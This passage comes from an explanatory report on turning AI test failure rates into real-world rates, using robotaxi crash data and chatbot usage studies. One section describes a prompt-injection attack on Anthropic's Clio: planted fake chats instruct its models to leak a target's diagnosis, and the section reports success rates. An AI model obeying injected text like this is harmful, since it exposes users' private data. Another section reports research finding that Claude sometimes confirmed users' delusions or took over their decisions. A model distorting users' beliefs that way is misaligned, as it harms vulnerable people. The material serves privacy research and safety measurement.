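Adjusting Tesla's figures had the opposite effect. From 2018 to early 2021, the company published quarterly crash rates for driving with Autopilot and for driving without it but with safety features such as automatic emergency braking. On average, the rate with Autopilot was 43% lower.

Goodall points out that 93% of Autopilot miles were on freeways, compared with 30% of the other miles. Tesla didn't publish separate rates by type of road, so Goodall assumed that crashes were 2.01 times as common per mile off the freeway, as in the study of everyday driving. Suppose f is the crash rate on freeways with Autopilot. Then:

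reported rate = f × (0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01)

adjusted rate = f × (0.28 + 0.72 × 2.01)

The second line uses the ordinary American mix of 28% freeway and 72% other roads. In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's figures implied 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot, which makes f about 22.3 and the adjusted rate about 38.6. The rate without Autopilot rises only from 48.8 to 49.5, because those drivers already had a fairly ordinary mix of roads. With this adjustment, Autopilot's advantage falls from 51% to 22%.

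Across all eleven quarters, its average advantage falls from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters Autopilot comes out worse.

Goodall also adjusted for age. Tesla owners were mostly middle-aged or older, and few were under 25, the age group that crashes most. Adjusting the estimated crash rates to match the age distribution of all US drivers raised them by about 11%. The adjustment matters for comparisons with the general public, but not for the comparison between driving with and without Autopilot, because Goodall assumed the same driver ages for both.

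The 10% figure is very uncertain because it assumes that crashes are 2.01 times as common off the freeway as on it. If that ratio were 2.3, Autopilot's advantage would disappear. If Goodall had used only severe crashes, the ratio would have been 1.83 and the advantage about 15%. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed. For airbag crashes alone, the ratio was about 0.9, which would give Autopilot an advantage of 47%, but that ratio is very unreliable because it comes from only about nine crashes.

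The share of miles on freeways is also uncertain because it comes from 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, driven largely around Boston. Goodall's reanalysis shows that Tesla's raw comparison was not good evidence that Autopilot prevents crashes, but it doesn't establish how large the real effect was. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) describes how Tesla later changed its categories and revised its past figures.

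### Criticisms of the Waymo studies

Waymo employees wrote most of the studies, and their adjustments for place, time and unreported human crashes all tend to favour the company. But Waymo must report crashes by law, and it publishes its mileage by map cell so that others can repeat the calculations. IIHS checked the crashes independently, though it also had to take the mileage from Waymo. Its study found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction would still have been about 72% if all seven Waymo crashes of unknown severity had caused injuries.

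The two groups disagree most about San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate there at 2.40 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's 1.56 was only 35% lower. Compared with the rates from Chen and colleagues, 1.56 would be 73% lower before reweighting and 81% lower after. This is probably because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo drove roughly within San Francisco County. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may also contribute. The choice of comparison area made more difference here than the reweighting.

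No similar check is possible for Waymo's competitors. US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues note in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that only one company had published enough data for a rigorous analysis by December 2025. Researchers can still study the mix of crash types without mileage, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does, but they need mileage to tell whether a company's cars crash more or less often overall.

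Unreported human crashes also make the comparison uncertain. The US road safety agency estimates that people don't report 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that cause injury. Waymo adjusts the human rate for crashes with any injury using the national 32% estimate, though the true figure may differ between cities. Without this adjustment, Waymo's reduction in these crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, where its reductions are just as large. Waymo (2025) stopped displaying comparisons of all police-reported crashes because California's records miss many that only damage property.

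Empty cars may also lower the injury rate. About half of the Waymo cars in IIHS's 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. But Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty, so the airbag figures suggest that empty cars explain only a small part of the gap.

Waymo's cars have still driven too few miles to say much about deaths. At the human rate in the IIHS study, cars driving 271 million miles would be involved in fatal crashes about six times. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved only twice, the difference would not be statistically significant. Waymo therefore groups deaths with serious injuries. It also cites simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are weaker evidence than results from real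 roads, especially as Waymo ran them itself.

Adjusting for expansion to new areas is harder, because the human benchmarks leave out freeways and the cities in the data have little snow. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies. Waymo's record in newer cities is encouraging, with an injury rate 84% below the human rate in Austin and 87% below it in Atlanta. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) had already reported an overall reduction of about 80% at 7.1 million miles. Similar results are therefore plausible in other warm cities, but the data don't cover conditions like those on a Minnesota freeway in winter.

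All these figures also count only collisions. Streetsblog USA objects that they leave out other failures, such as blocking emergency vehicles or illegally passing school buses.

### What carries over to AI models

The basic comparison would work for a chatbot. Suppose the charity's volunteers give harmful replies in 3 of every 10,000 information requests and 100 of every 10,000 conversations about distress. If 30% of their conversations involve distress, their overall rate is about 32 per 10,000. The charity tests a model on a mix with only 5% distress, and the model's rate is 15 per 10,000. On that easier mix, the volunteers' rate would have been only about 8, so the model's rate is nearly twice as high as theirs, even though it is less than half their unadjusted rate.

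The data for a similar adjustment would be much harder to get for a chatbot. Nobody disputes when a car drove a mile or which map cell it was in, but two reviewers may disagree even about whether a conversation involves distress. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that even for cars, dividing crashes by miles isn't enough unless the places and conditions also match. There is less agreement about which conditions to match for a chatbot.

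Governments also count human traffic on most major roads, independently of robotaxi companies. Nobody keeps a similar public count of the questions people ask doctors, teachers or helpline volunteers, so there is usually no human benchmark to reweight. There is no public count of what people ask chatbots either. The developers hold those records, much as robotaxi companies hold their mileage records.

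## How can anyone find out what people use AI models for?

Developers have records of people's conversations with their AI models, but they can't simply publish them, because people discuss their illnesses, marriages and employers' secrets in them. There are also far too many conversations for a developer's staff to read. Developers have therefore started using AI models to sort the conversations, and they publish only the totals. Independent researchers get conversations from volunteers or from free chatbots.

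### Letting the categories emerge

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built for this purpose. It works in stages:

1. A small, cheap model reads each conversation and extracts facets, which are attributes such as its language, its length and a short summary of what the user wanted. The model has instructions to leave out private details.
2. Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
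3. The k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into clusters. It assigns each summary to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the clusters settle. Clio then drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster, writes a title and description, and arranges the clusters into a hierarchy.
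5. A model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description contains private information.

For example, one person asked a chatbot to write a caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing. Clio put this in a cluster of requests for social media captions, which belongs to a larger group on social media content and a still larger one on digital marketing.

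To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio put 94% of them under the right subject, and did almost as well in its worst language. On a second set, about subjects such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. Claude can probably sort conversations it invented more easily than real ones, but staff also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some of the subjects. That could matter to the charity's text service, because someone may ask about housing for half an hour before mentioning suicide. But when the summaries did leave something out, they typically kept the more harmful requests.

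Tamkin and colleagues estimated that sorting 100,000 conversations with this method would cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each, using 2024 models and prices.

In a random sample of a million conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans, web and mobile app development made up over 10%. Writing, research and education each made up 6% to 10%. Clio can also break down one attribute of conversations by another, such as topic by language. This showed that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about elderly care.

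Clusters are hard to use as strata, however. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations form a continuum, so the boundaries between clusters are partly arbitrary, and two clusters may describe the same behaviour. Running the analysis again with a different number of clusters could move the boundaries. This matters little for discovering unexpected uses, which is what Anthropic designed Clio for, but converting a failure rate from testing to use requires each stratum to mean the same thing in both.

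### Fixing the categories in advance

OpenAI chooses its categories beforehand. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides the resulting data for anyone to download. The figures in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) run from July 2024 to September 2026 and cover the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. They leave out enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that they probably understate business and technical use.

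The data dictionary that OpenAI published with the first version explains the method. Each month, OpenAI sampled 100,000 messages from accounts with a declared age of at least 18, and software removed personal details. An AI model then read each message in the context of the conversation so far and chose one of 24 labels, including "other" and "unclear". OpenAI publishes only the seven topics into which it groups these labels:

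| Topic | Labels |
|---|---|
| Practical guidance | How-to advice; tutoring; creative ideas; health, fitness, beauty and self-care |
| Seeking information | Specific facts; products; cooking |
| Writing | Editing; personal messages; translation; arguments and summaries; fiction |
| Technical help | Calculation; data analysis; programming |
| Multimedia | Making images; analysing images; other media |
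| Self-expression | Greetings and chitchat; relationships and personal reflection; games and role play |
| Other | Questions about the model; other; unclear |

Other classifiers label whether a message is part of someone's job, and whether the user is asking for information, requesting a piece of work or just expressing something. For US messages, another classifier assigns one of 332 work activities from O*NET, a catalogue of what people do in their jobs.

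With 100,000 messages, chance error is small. A topic with a 5% share has a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. In a subgroup of 500 messages, as a small US state might have, the standard error would be about 1 point.

Some of the figures need converting before they describe a use mix. OpenAI reports what share of each topic comes from each age group, but someone who wants the use mix of young adults needs the reverse:

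topic's share of a group's messages = group's share of the topic × topic's share of all messages ÷ group's share of all messages

If writing made up 25% of all messages, and people under 25 sent 40% of the writing messages and 30% of all messages, then writing would be a third of the messages they sent. OpenAI doesn't publish a breakdown that combines topic, age and work status, so anyone who needs one has to make an assumption or calculate a range.

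### Evidence from outside the developers

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* reports on 73,852 people in the US who agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations with researchers from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations, about one per person per week. A language model used the person's side of each conversation to assign it a main subject from a list of 28.

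The Rutgers researchers can choose what to count without relying on OpenAI. They found, for instance, that users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of political conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. Such figures help in estimating harm, because a wrong answer does more damage when nobody checks it. But people who will share a year of conversations may differ from those who won't, since someone who asks ChatGPT about an affair, a crime or a plan to harm themselves has a reason not to join.

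WildChat is a public dataset of a million conversations. According to Tamkin and colleagues, its creators collected them by offering free use of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Tamkin's team ran Clio on WildChat and found many requests for prompts to feed into image generators. Such requests were not among the leading uses of Claude. In LMSYS, another public dataset, more people were testing what models could do. Coding made up 15% to 25% of conversations in both datasets and on Claude, but the other main uses differed markedly.

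WildChat's users used an unusual website to try models that are now old. The public version of the dataset also lacks some of the conversations that safety researchers most want to see. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) note in *CLIOPATRA* that several sensitive chats have since disappeared from the public version.

Surveys can reach users of every chatbot, including those whose developers publish no usage data. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of US adults. But surveys rely on people's memory and honesty, and the share of people who use a model for a given purpose doesn't show how much of the model's total use is for that purpose.

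Outside researchers can also study a developer's own data with the developer's help. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which three institutions designed their own studies using Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Stanford and Oxford each analysed about 250,000 Claude conversations, and the evaluator METR analysed about 250,000 from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic decided which customers were eligible and reviewed every cluster by hand before sharing it.

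| Source | What it covers | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Clio's published results | Conversations on personal Claude accounts | Businesses, and developers who build Claude into their own products |
| OpenAI Signals | Messages from adults on personal ChatGPT plans | Enterprise accounts, Codex, minors |
| Rutgers panel | ChatGPT conversations of US adults who volunteered | Other countries, minors, people unwilling to share |
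| WildChat | Free use of two older OpenAI models on one website | Users of current products, some sensitive chats |
| Pew survey | What US adults say they do | Other countries, minors, the amount of each use |

### How much use is about health?

Even with perfect data, the share of each use depends on the definition of that use and on what is counted. Health is a good example. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* gives OpenAI's figures, which can be compared with those from Rutgers:

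| Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What share of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about healthcare? | Over 5% | Fierce Healthcare |
| What share of conversations are mainly about health and medicine? | 10.2% | Rutgers University |
| What share are about health at all, including emotional support? | 22% | Rutgers University |
| What share of users ask about healthcare in a given week? | About 25% | Fierce Healthcare |
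| What share of people had at least one conversation in the study with health as a main or secondary subject? | 49% | Rutgers University |

Emotional support accounts for only part of the difference between 10.2% and 22%. It makes up 20% of the broader group, or about 4.4% of all conversations. Removing it leaves 17.6% of all conversations, still well above 10.2%, probably because the broader count includes conversations that touch on health but are mainly about something else, such as work or food.

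Counting messages instead of conversations can change a share even more. Suppose 5% of conversations are about distress and last for 40 messages, while the rest last for 4. These conversations about distress would then contain about a third of all messages. A failure rate therefore has to be combined with shares counted in the same unit, whether that is conversations or messages.

These choices can double a converted failure rate. Suppose the hypothetical model that fails on 10 in 1,000 health questions fails on 1 in 1,000 of everything else. Its overall rate is 1.45 per 1,000 if health is 5% of use, 1.9 if it is 10.2%, and 3.0 if it is 22%. Someone who mistook the 49% of people for a share of use would get 5.4. The right share uses the same definition of health as the test that produced the 10 in 1,000 figure.

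The share of conversations about health also varies by time of day, so the hours of use matter here as they did for Waymo's cars. In the Rutgers data, that share peaks at about one in eight around 5 and 6 am.

### When the classifier is wrong

Clio, Signals and the Rutgers study all use AI models to sort conversations, and sorting errors distort small shares the most. If a classifier looks for conversations about distress, then:

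labelled share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

Suppose 2% of conversations involve distress. The classifier detects 90% of them but also flags 3% of the others. It will then label 4.7% of all conversations as distress (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.03), and most of these will be false alarms.

Clio's accuracy of 94% doesn't rule out this problem. The test had 20 subjects, each with about 5% of the conversations. If the errors were spread evenly, Clio wrongly assigned each subject about 0.3% of the conversations on other subjects. That hardly matters for a subject with a 5% share, but one with a true share of 0.1% would appear to have 0.4%.

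Real errors also vary between uses. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers, which look for conversations that break its rules. The classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role play on sensitive themes. But they often wrongly flagged requests for help with a CV, perhaps because CVs contain personal details, and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters. A developer that used those flags to estimate the share of harmful use would have missed some harmful conversations and counted some harmless ones.

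Reviewers who check a random sample by hand can estimate the detection and false alarm rates, and then correct the share:

true share = (labelled share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (4.74 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3), or 2%. The correction needs a good estimate of the false alarm rate. If reviewers estimate that rate at 2.5% instead of 3%, the corrected share rises to 2.6%.

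A classifier's errors don't cancel out when the same classifier is used on both the test and the target. In the developer's test of 100,000 conversations, 2,000 involved distress and had 40 failures, while the other 98,000 had 25. The classifier would label 4,740 conversations as distress, with about 37 failures, so the apparent failure rate for distress would be 78 per 10,000 instead of 200. At the charity, where 30% of conversations involve distress, the classifier would label a nearly correct 29%. But combining that share with the diluted failure rate gives an overall rate of about 25 per 10,000, less than half the correct rate of about 62 if all conversations not about distress form a single stratum.

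### An attack on Clio's privacy

According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, extensive testing has confirmed that Clio's outputs contain no identifiable private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found that Clio's successive filters reduced private information to undetectable levels. These protections apply to studies of general use, but when Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it leaves out the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

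Annamalai and colleagues designed an attack on the protected version of Clio. The attacker knows a few facts about someone, such as their age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their disease. The attacker writes a fake chat containing the same facts, so that Clio will put it in the same cluster as the person's real chat. The fake chat also contains prompt injections, which are instructions aimed at Clio's models. They tell the first model to leave the text unchanged, and they tell the model that writes the cluster's description to include the target's medical details.

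The attack exploits the minimum cluster size, which is meant to protect users. If the minimum is 50, the attacker submits 49 copies of the fake chat. Clio drops the cluster unless it contains at least one other conversation, so a published description suggests that the target's conversation is in the cluster.

The researchers ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, with 100 invented medical chats hidden among 1,000 real ones from WildChat. When Clio ran on Qwen models and the attacker named a disease only if the published description contained one, the attack extracted the right disease from up to 65% of the invented chats, and almost every disease it named was correct. With Anthropic's Claude models, for which Anthropic had written Clio's prompts, the figure was 17%, and every disease named was correct.

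Larger datasets offered more protection. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack succeeded on 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The final audit rejected none of the 163 descriptions from which the researchers had extracted a disease. It gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score, on the grounds that they contained no names and only common facts about age, gender and illness.

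A real attack would be harder than these figures suggest, because Anthropic analyses only a sample of conversations. If it sampled one in 1,000, the attacker would have to submit about 49,000 copies to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation would have only a one in 1,000 chance of being included. The risk to any particular user is therefore probably small. But the experiment shows that Clio's layers of filters can all fail together, which weakens the claim that testing has shown it protects privacy.

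Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic before publication. The company questioned how feasible it was, acknowledged the overall risk, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. When it announced the pilot with outside institutions in August 2026, it reported that independent testers had been unable to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not consider an outsider who plants conversations, and that giving more researchers access gives more people a reason to try.

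### What differential privacy would add, and what it costs

Filters like Clio's come with no guarantee. Differential privacy provides one by adding random noise to whatever the developer publishes, so that for any possible result:

probability of the result with a given message in the data ≤ e^ε × its probability without that message + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. OpenAI uses an ε of 2 for Signals, so including a particular message can make any published result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ.

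Adding noise makes the Signals figures only slightly less accurate because they are counts in fixed categories, and one message can change only a few counts by a small amount. OpenAI's formula implies noise with a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 25 messages per count, and a further refinement lets the company use less. In a monthly sample of 100,000, 25 messages is 0.025 percentage points. The noise would matter in a category with 30 messages, which might be the kind of rare and dangerous use that a safety researcher is looking for.

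The guarantee also covers individual messages rather than people. For someone with ten messages in the data, the limit of 7.4 rises to 7.4¹⁰, or about 500 million. That is a worst case, but a limit that high gives frequent users very little formal protection.

Written descriptions are harder to protect than counts. Annamalai and colleagues tested Urania, a system like Clio with differential privacy, using Claude models. The attacker's accuracy fell from 100% to 65% with an ε of 50, and to 48% with an ε of 25. These settings are extremely weak (e^25 is about 72 billion), but the noise still helped because it sometimes added a disease to a description when no conversation in the cluster had mentioned one. As a result, neither an attacker nor an honest researcher can tell which diseases people had actually mentioned. Even at weak settings, Urania's descriptions also covered noticeably less of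 what people had talked about.

Fixed categories give some protection against this kind of attack, because a classifier that can only choose from a list can't write out someone's diagnosis. Annamalai and colleagues suggest that attackers might still identify people from rare combinations of labels, or use fake accounts to get around OpenAI's rule of publishing only results that combine data from at least 100 users. They haven't tested either method.

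### Do the published categories suit safety work?

The published categories mostly describe topics. Grouping uses by topic is a reasonable first step, but the harm from a failure also depends on how vulnerable the user is, what is at stake, and whether the model can take actions or only write text. The regularly published figures contain little about these factors.

OpenAI's instructions to its classifier show that one topic can cover very different uses. The label for health, fitness, beauty and self-care covers both "Give me tips for reducing stress" and "How to do my eyebrows". Someone who writes that they are feeling worried gets the same label as someone planning a wedding anniversary. The published topic, self-expression, also includes greetings and requests for the model to play a Klingon. The charity couldn't use these categories to estimate how much use involves distress. The Rutgers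 figure of about 4.4% for emotional support is closer to what it needs, but doesn't distinguish people who had a bad day at work from people in immediate danger.

Developers could measure more than they publish. A facet in Clio can record the answer to any question about a conversation. After releasing a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer, Anthropic ran Clio on conversations in which Claude was doing so. It has also had Claude rate how concerning conversations were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the ratings agreed well with those of its staff (rank correlation 0.84). Tamkin and colleagues cite privacy and competition as reasons developers hesitate to release usage data.

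Privacy seems a weak reason not to publish a few totals of this kind. The noise in Signals grows with the square root of the number of breakdowns that a message can affect, which was 21 in the first version. Adding another breakdown, such as whether the user seems to be in distress, would increase the noise in every figure by only about 2%. If 2% of messages involved distress, the count would be about 2,000, and noise of 25 messages would hardly affect it. The classifier's false alarms would cause much more error, so OpenAI would also have to publish how often its labels were wrong.

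More detailed figures would still leave out services like the charity's. Such a service normally reaches a model through an API, the interface that lets other organisations build the model into their own software. Clio's published results exclude API customers. Signals, the Rutgers panel and WildChat cover people using ChatGPT or a free website. The charity will have to sort its own conversations with a classifier, which would cost about $50 per 100,000 at Clio's prices. It will also need people to check enough of them to correct the classifier's mistakes.

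## Which users and uses does an average failure rate hide?

An average failure rate can hide failures in any group too small to affect it much. Distress accounts for 30% of the charity's conversations, so failures there strongly affect its overall rate. Distress makes up a much smaller share of a general chatbot's use, so the chatbot could often fail people in crisis without changing its average much.

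Suppose 0.05% of messages to a chatbot contain signs of suicidal thoughts, and 9% of the replies to them fail. These failures add 0.0005 × 0.09, or 4.5 per 100,000 messages, to the overall failure rate. If 1 in 1,000 of the other replies fail, the overall rate is about 104.5 per 100,000. Doubling the failure rate for the suicidal messages to 18% would raise the overall rate only to about 109, and 5% fewer failures among the other replies would cancel the increase. At a billion messages a day, even the original 9% would mean 45,000 failed replies to suicidal messages every day.

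The failure rates in this example are invented, but 0.05% is a real estimate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these figures for ChatGPT:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

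The two suicide figures use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than a billion weekly users. If the share hasn't changed, it would now represent at least 1.5 million people, but OpenAI warned in 2025 that its estimates might change materially. Its next major update on the subject, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), gave no new percentages.

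ABC7 News also reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time. This figure appears to come from a test of deliberately difficult conversations, on which the model scored 91%. OpenAI had cautioned that error rates on such tests don't represent ordinary use.

### Users, conversations and messages

OpenAI's share of users with signs of psychosis or mania is seven times its share of messages. The two are related as follows:

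share of messages = share of users × affected messages per affected user ÷ messages per average user

If the average user sent 35 messages a week, the affected users would have sent an average of about 5 messages with such signs. OpenAI rounded its figures, so the number could be between about 2 and 8. The affected users' other messages may have been about unrelated topics, such as recipes or work.

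A few very heavy users can have the opposite effect. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* describes research on delusions, which analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people, or about 21,000 each. These 19 people would count as much in a rate per message as 10,000 people who each sent 40 messages, but only as 19 people in a rate per user.

The failure rate per conversation depends on the conversation's length. Suppose each reply has a 0.1% chance of failing, independently of the others, and a conversation fails if any reply does. A conversation with 4 replies then has a 0.4% chance of failing, and one with 200 replies has an 18% chance.

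The share of people affected also depends on the period measured. If 0.15% of people show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, the share over a year could be from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to nearly 8%, if they are different people every week. Surveys often ask whether someone has ever done something, which gives much higher figures than asking about a single week. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 19.2% of young people had ever asked a chatbot for mental-health advice. About a sixth of them, or 3.2% of all respondents, did so at least weekly.

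Measuring how many people a failure reaches requires a rate per user. A rate per message is more useful for estimating how many failures reviewers would find in a random sample of messages.

### What counts as a mental-health conversation?

In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the share of conversations about mental health depends on the definition. They used an AI classifier on 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, the public dataset collected through a free website. Under a narrow definition, which required a real person to be asking explicitly for help with a psychological problem, 0.21% of conversations qualified. Under a broad definition, which required only that mental health come up, even as a side issue, 4.90% qualified, 23 times as many.

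The broad figure is the less certain of the two. Human reviewers checked 370 conversations and found that the classifier had detected 87% of those about mental health and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. Of its flags, 67% were correct. These rates imply that it flagged about 13% of the checked conversations, far more than the broad estimate of 4.9%, so the reviewers were probably checking a different rule or an unusual sample. If the 5% false alarm rate applied to the whole dataset, false alarms alone could explain almost the entire broad estimate.

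Surveys of people give even higher figures. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites estimates that 24% to 47% of adults have used chatbots for mental-health support. Published figures for mental-health use therefore range from 0.01% to 47%, and they could all be right because they measure different things.

McBain and colleagues recommend reporting three tiers separately: crises, requests for help in clinical terms, and broader emotional or personal conversations. This would also help with failure rates, because each tier needs its own definition of failure. In a crisis, the main concern is whether the model notices the danger and directs the person to help. In everyday emotional conversations, it may be whether the person comes to depend on the model.

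### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Some harmful conversations don't look like a crisis at all. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Claude might distort people's beliefs or take over their decisions. They ran Clio, Anthropic's tool for sorting conversations, on 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of what the researchers call disempowerment potential:

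- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could give someone false beliefs. In severe cases the model confirmed delusions, for example that a network of relatives and officials was persecuting the user.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user relies on the model for moral judgements, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions, for instance by sending romantic messages that the model has written word for word.

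Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the severe forms, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two severe forms each had a rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. In about 1 in 300 conversations, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

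The rates varied greatly by subject:

| Subject | Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any kind |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Society and culture | about 5% |
| Healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
| Software development | below 1% |

Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, which lowers the average failure rate. A company that offered the same model mainly for relationship advice should expect a much higher rate than Claude's average.

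The first filter missed slightly more than 10% of the conversations it should have kept, so the true rates may be slightly higher than these estimates. More than 95% of the AI ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would fail it only on the severe ones.

#### Potential and actual harm

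A conversation with disempowerment potential doesn't necessarily harm anyone. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about their own health. Whether the visit disempowers the patient depends on how the doctor uses this power.

The researchers looked for signs of actual harm within the same conversation, such as regret or actions the user took because of a false belief. They found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and actual action distortion in 0.018% (roughly 270). Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude later wrote, "it wasn't me". Most of those who had acted on false beliefs still held them.

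Sharma and colleagues consider these figures likely to be lower bounds, since someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so. They are probably right about regret, but the figure for false beliefs could be too high or too low, because the classifier has only the transcript and some people who write that they have a stalker really do have one.

#### The rise over time

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited period, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

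Part of the rise came from conversations on the riskiest subjects becoming more common, but the rates within those subjects rose too. The mix of users within each subject may also have changed, so the higher rates don't show that the model got worse. Signs of vulnerability became much more common, perhaps because people grew more willing to confide in Claude or because more vulnerable people began rating conversations. As models make fewer basic errors, people also have fewer to complain about, which would raise the share of every other kind of rated conversation. The increase began around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but continued gradually for months, so Sharma and colleagues don't think the new models fully explain it.

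#### Users liked these conversations

Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which people had actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only when people's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, and in those cases users had often expressed regret.

A developer that treated a thumbs down as a failure would therefore count many of these conversations as successes. Training on these ratings could also encourage the behaviour. The researchers tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers in training, on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

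### The same advice for different people

Sorting by subject still leaves very different people in each group. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much these differences matter for advice on health and personal finance. They wrote questions anyone might ask, inspired by Reddit posts, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented profiles of clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might have a low income, heavy debts, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to.

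An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a user profile and once with one. Without a profile, the answers typically scored 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable users, the same answers scored 3, or "somewhat unsafe". Scores for users with low vulnerability stayed at 5 or rose to 6. For users with medium vulnerability, scores fell by about a point on health and hardly changed on finance.

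If 10% of users were highly vulnerable and scored 3, while the rest scored 5, the average would be 4.8. Someone who saw only the average would have little reason to suspect a problem.

Even people who say a good deal about themselves may get advice that doesn't suit them. The researchers asked people which facts they would be most likely to mention, and asked professionals which ones mattered most. The two rankings largely agreed. Adding five of these facts to the question raised the score for highly vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4, which was still about a point below the score from a judge that didn't see the profile.

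The size of the gap is uncertain. The study used only three profiles for each level of vulnerability on each theme, and the researchers picked the ones they considered best, so the profiles don't represent real users. Nobody compared the AI judge's scores with those of experts, and a description of someone's troubles might lead it to mark an answer down too far. Kempermann and colleagues regard the gap's appearance across all three models and both subjects as preliminary evidence that the judge is reliable, but one judge scored everything, so a biased judge would produce the same pattern. Identical advice is plausibly riskier for someone with no savings than for someone with plenty, but the two-point drop doesn't measure how much more often such people come to harm.

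### Age and conversation length

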